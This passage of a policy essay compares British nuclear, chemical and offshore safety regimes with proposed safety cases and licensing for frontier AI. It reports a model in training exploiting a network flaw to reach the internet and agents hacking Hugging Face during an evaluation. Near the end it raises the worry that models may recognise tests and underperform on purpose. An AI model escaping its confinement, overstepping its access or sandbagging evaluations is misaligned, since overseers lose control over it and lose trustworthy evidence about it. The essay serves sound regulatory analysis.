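The second claim is true of every industry here, since the people who run a plant usually know it better than an inspector does. But knowledge inside the organisation did not protect Windscale, where managers overruled their technical staff and nobody recorded Terence Price's warning about the chimneys.

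According to the Chinese journalist 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's proposal would have a colleague outside the training team look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team would have to reply, and the document would then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom could stop the training run. The leader in charge of the run would be directly responsible for the safety case, and safety would count in performance reviews.

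A dissent report would have recorded Price's warning, but it might not have persuaded managers under orders to supply a hydrogen bomb programme. The leaders who hold OpenAI's vetoes also have reasons to want new models. Mowshowitz would extend vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power is not confined to one level of management.

Flixborough is the harder case because nobody at Nypro had imagined an instant disaster, so even a conscientious author would have left the explosion out of a safety report. Mowshowitz similarly worries that OpenAI's guidelines rely too much on listing risks. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the AI Security Institute say that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for frontier AI. AI developers know more about their models than any outsider, but they may still know too little to write one.

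One way to learn more is to study near misses. CIMAH made companies report a serious escape of dangerous material even if it hurt nobody. Mowshowitz wants AI companies to go further and record an incident whenever a model attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard stops it. Critchley had similarly wanted reactor engineers to learn from small faults.

### Can companies start by regulating themselves?

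The Atomic Energy Authority regulated its own reactors before the Windscale fire. The Robens committee recommended more self-regulation two years before Flixborough, and BP was assessing offshore risks before the law required it. In each industry, voluntary safety work came first and binding duties followed a disaster.

This record is biased against self-regulation because accidents lead to inquiries, while accidents that companies prevent privately leave little evidence. A chemical company that privately reviewed its plant in 1970 and replaced a weak pipe would not appear in the record.

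AI companies have also stopped work voluntarily. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence, Help Net Security reported. In September a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to reach the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

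These were real losses, and a fair account of self-regulation would include them. But both of OpenAI's halts followed incidents, and each time OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume. When the NII stopped work on the boilers at Hartlepool, the generating board could not resume it just because it judged its own design good enough.

The companies no longer argue that self-regulation is enough. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote for OpenAI that the company wanted mandatory national safety requirements and would support state laws until Congress acted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a single company could put the public at risk by abandoning its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

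A modest version of the third claim holds up. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues think safety cases are currently most useful for a company's internal decisions, and Wilkinson found that offshore operators learned most from preparing theirs. Voluntary safety cases could give companies and future inspectors useful practice, but they don't give anyone outside the company the power to refuse permission.

### Permission before release

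Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly justify the release of a finished system. The developer tests the model, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development. Test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. They want AI developers to address safety earlier, for example by changing how a model is trained to limit what it can do with dangerous weapons.

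Nuclear licensing is a better example for AI safety cases than the engine, because inspectors made decisions at several stages while the operator could still alter the plant. The costly redesign at Hartlepool is a good reason to look for problems sooner.

The AI incidents of 2026 strengthen the case for earlier reports. OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July during an evaluation, and the September escape happened in training, so a report due at release would have come too late for either. The legal documents still mostly cover release, and OpenAI's framework for California and the EU covers internal use in only some cases. OpenAI's September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). In its November account, OpenAI partly closes this gap by requiring a safety review before a model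 moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise the idea of a separate safety case for the first phase of training, because it would split up a process whose parts affect one another. Nuclear practice is evidence against this objection. Licensees made separate submissions at different stages, and this worked because one inspectorate followed the plant from siting to operation and could revisit earlier assumptions. AI companies could divide the work in the same way if the same reviewers saw all of it.

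Amodei has proposed a law closer to the nuclear model. On 30 November he called for risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent tests, and government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. State agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

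The longer wait is about as long as CIMAH's notice period for a new activity, which could run out before anyone at HSE had opened the report. The same could happen with AI unless the law also specified who had to examine the model during the wait and what would follow if they had not finished. Amodei's proposed power to block a model would help, but an overworked regulator might still let the period run out.

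He would also keep companies liable for harm under existing law, even if they complied with the new rules. The nuclear Act of 1959 went further by letting a farmer claim without proving negligence. That may be worth copying for AI, since someone harmed by a model would have as much trouble investigating its training as the farmer would have had investigating a reactor.

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of Congress, has proposed a licence for the company itself. AI companies worth at least $1 billion would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority. Charters would need renewal every ten years, and high-risk systems would also need approval before release. The plan is a framework that she has not introduced as a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). It is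 modelled on national banks, but a charter combined with approval for each system also resembles a nuclear licence combined with approval at each stage. The plan does not define an AI company, a difficulty similar to one the 1959 Act avoided by covering reactors of any size.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, were unsure what form congressional action would take after the November elections and expected states might move faster. A bipartisan draft from June would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Such a law could remove California's duties before anything comparable replaced them, depending on its final wording.

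### Tonnes and computing power

CIMAH required a safety report from sites that held more than a set tonnage of dangerous substances. AI laws set similar thresholds by the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, while California sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ would therefore come under the EU's stricter duties but fall below California's threshold.

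The chemical and computing thresholds are both arbitrary near the limit, and both need rules for adding quantities together. CIMAH combined a company's neighbouring stores of chlorine, and California's law adds later training to the original run. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ would bring the model under the law.

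The chemical rules were in one way more refined than a threshold for computing power, which applies one quantity to every model. They set a far lower threshold for methyl isocyanate than for chlorine. A computing threshold also goes out of date faster, because better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power, while a tonne of chlorine is as poisonous now as it was in 1984.

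Lehane wants national rules based on what a model can do, which would correct for both problems. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* goes further and argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The drawback is that a developer can only measure capabilities once there is a model to test. It can estimate a model's computing power before training starts, just as a distributor knows how much chlorine it has ordered. It is therefore better to use computing power to decide when a first document is required, and capabilities to decide how strict the later ones should be.

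### Who would read the documents?

Buhl and colleagues accept that regulators would need enough capacity to review safety cases. The chemical regime shows what can happen when they lack it. HSE took on CIMAH with a shrinking inspectorate, and two years after the deadline most reports still did not fully meet the requirements. The Offshore Safety Division, by contrast, had the money to recruit. An AI law that required a regulator's acceptance of safety cases without paying for reviewers would probably produce long delays or careless approvals.

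Regulators are short of expertise as well as staff, because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, just as most reactor experts worked for the Atomic Energy Authority in 1959. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access". They would have more information than a CIMAH inspector had, but working beside a company's staff every day may make it harder for them to recommend a halt.

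Licensed third parties could add capacity, but they can only find what they are instructed to look for. Lloyd's Register and similar bodies already surveyed and certified North Sea installations before Piper Alpha, and that system did not prevent the disaster.

### How far does the comparison hold?

A chemical works stands in one place and contains substances whose dangers chemists have already measured, and its operator can map the people living nearby. A frontier model has users all over the world who can ask it for almost anything, and OpenAI warns that each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. Nuclear inspectors could also rely on a reactor's distance from people if its other protections failed. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access for a similar purpose, but that protection largely ends when the public starts using the model.

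A model can also affect the evidence about itself, because it may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues ask whether future models might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. None of the British regimes had to deal with this, since engineers testing a valve could assume that it would not behave better because they were watching. The regimes' methods for judging test results could therefore mislead an AI regulator who borrowed them unchanged.

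However, the older plants were less predictable than they now look, as the corrosion in the Magnox reactors showed. The government still demanded documents, but the uncertainty limited how much anyone could conclude from them.

In an example safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year that the system kills 1,000 or more people. Nobody could confirm from experience that the risk was lower, because 95% confidence would require about 30 million years of operation without such an event. By 1974, the Magnox reactors had together run for about 200 years. Anthropic researchers (2024) also hoped that a safety case would set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Any such limit for AI would depend almost entirely on the quality of the argument.

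The age of these regimes does not show that they worked. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, although most practitioners believe they are. Neither the accident figures under CIMAH nor the short record of the early nuclear stations can show whether they are. Safety cases have also been known to fail. The Nimrod aircraft that burned over Afghanistan had one, and it had missed the danger. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that only confirm what a company already wants to believe. They report that the AI researcher Greenblatt thinks safety cases make people reason worse and would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence.

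The hardest question for advocates is what a regulator should do when nobody can complete a safety case. Under the offshore rules, an operator that could not make its case could not operate. If Buhl, Hilton and colleagues are right about the state of the science, a regulator applying that rule strictly to the most dangerous models would have to refuse all of them. Some people would welcome this, including Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei opposes a ban or a general pause, so his system would need a standard that companies can meet with incomplete arguments. CIMAH had such a standard, but a company could meet it by accurately describing a badly protected plant.
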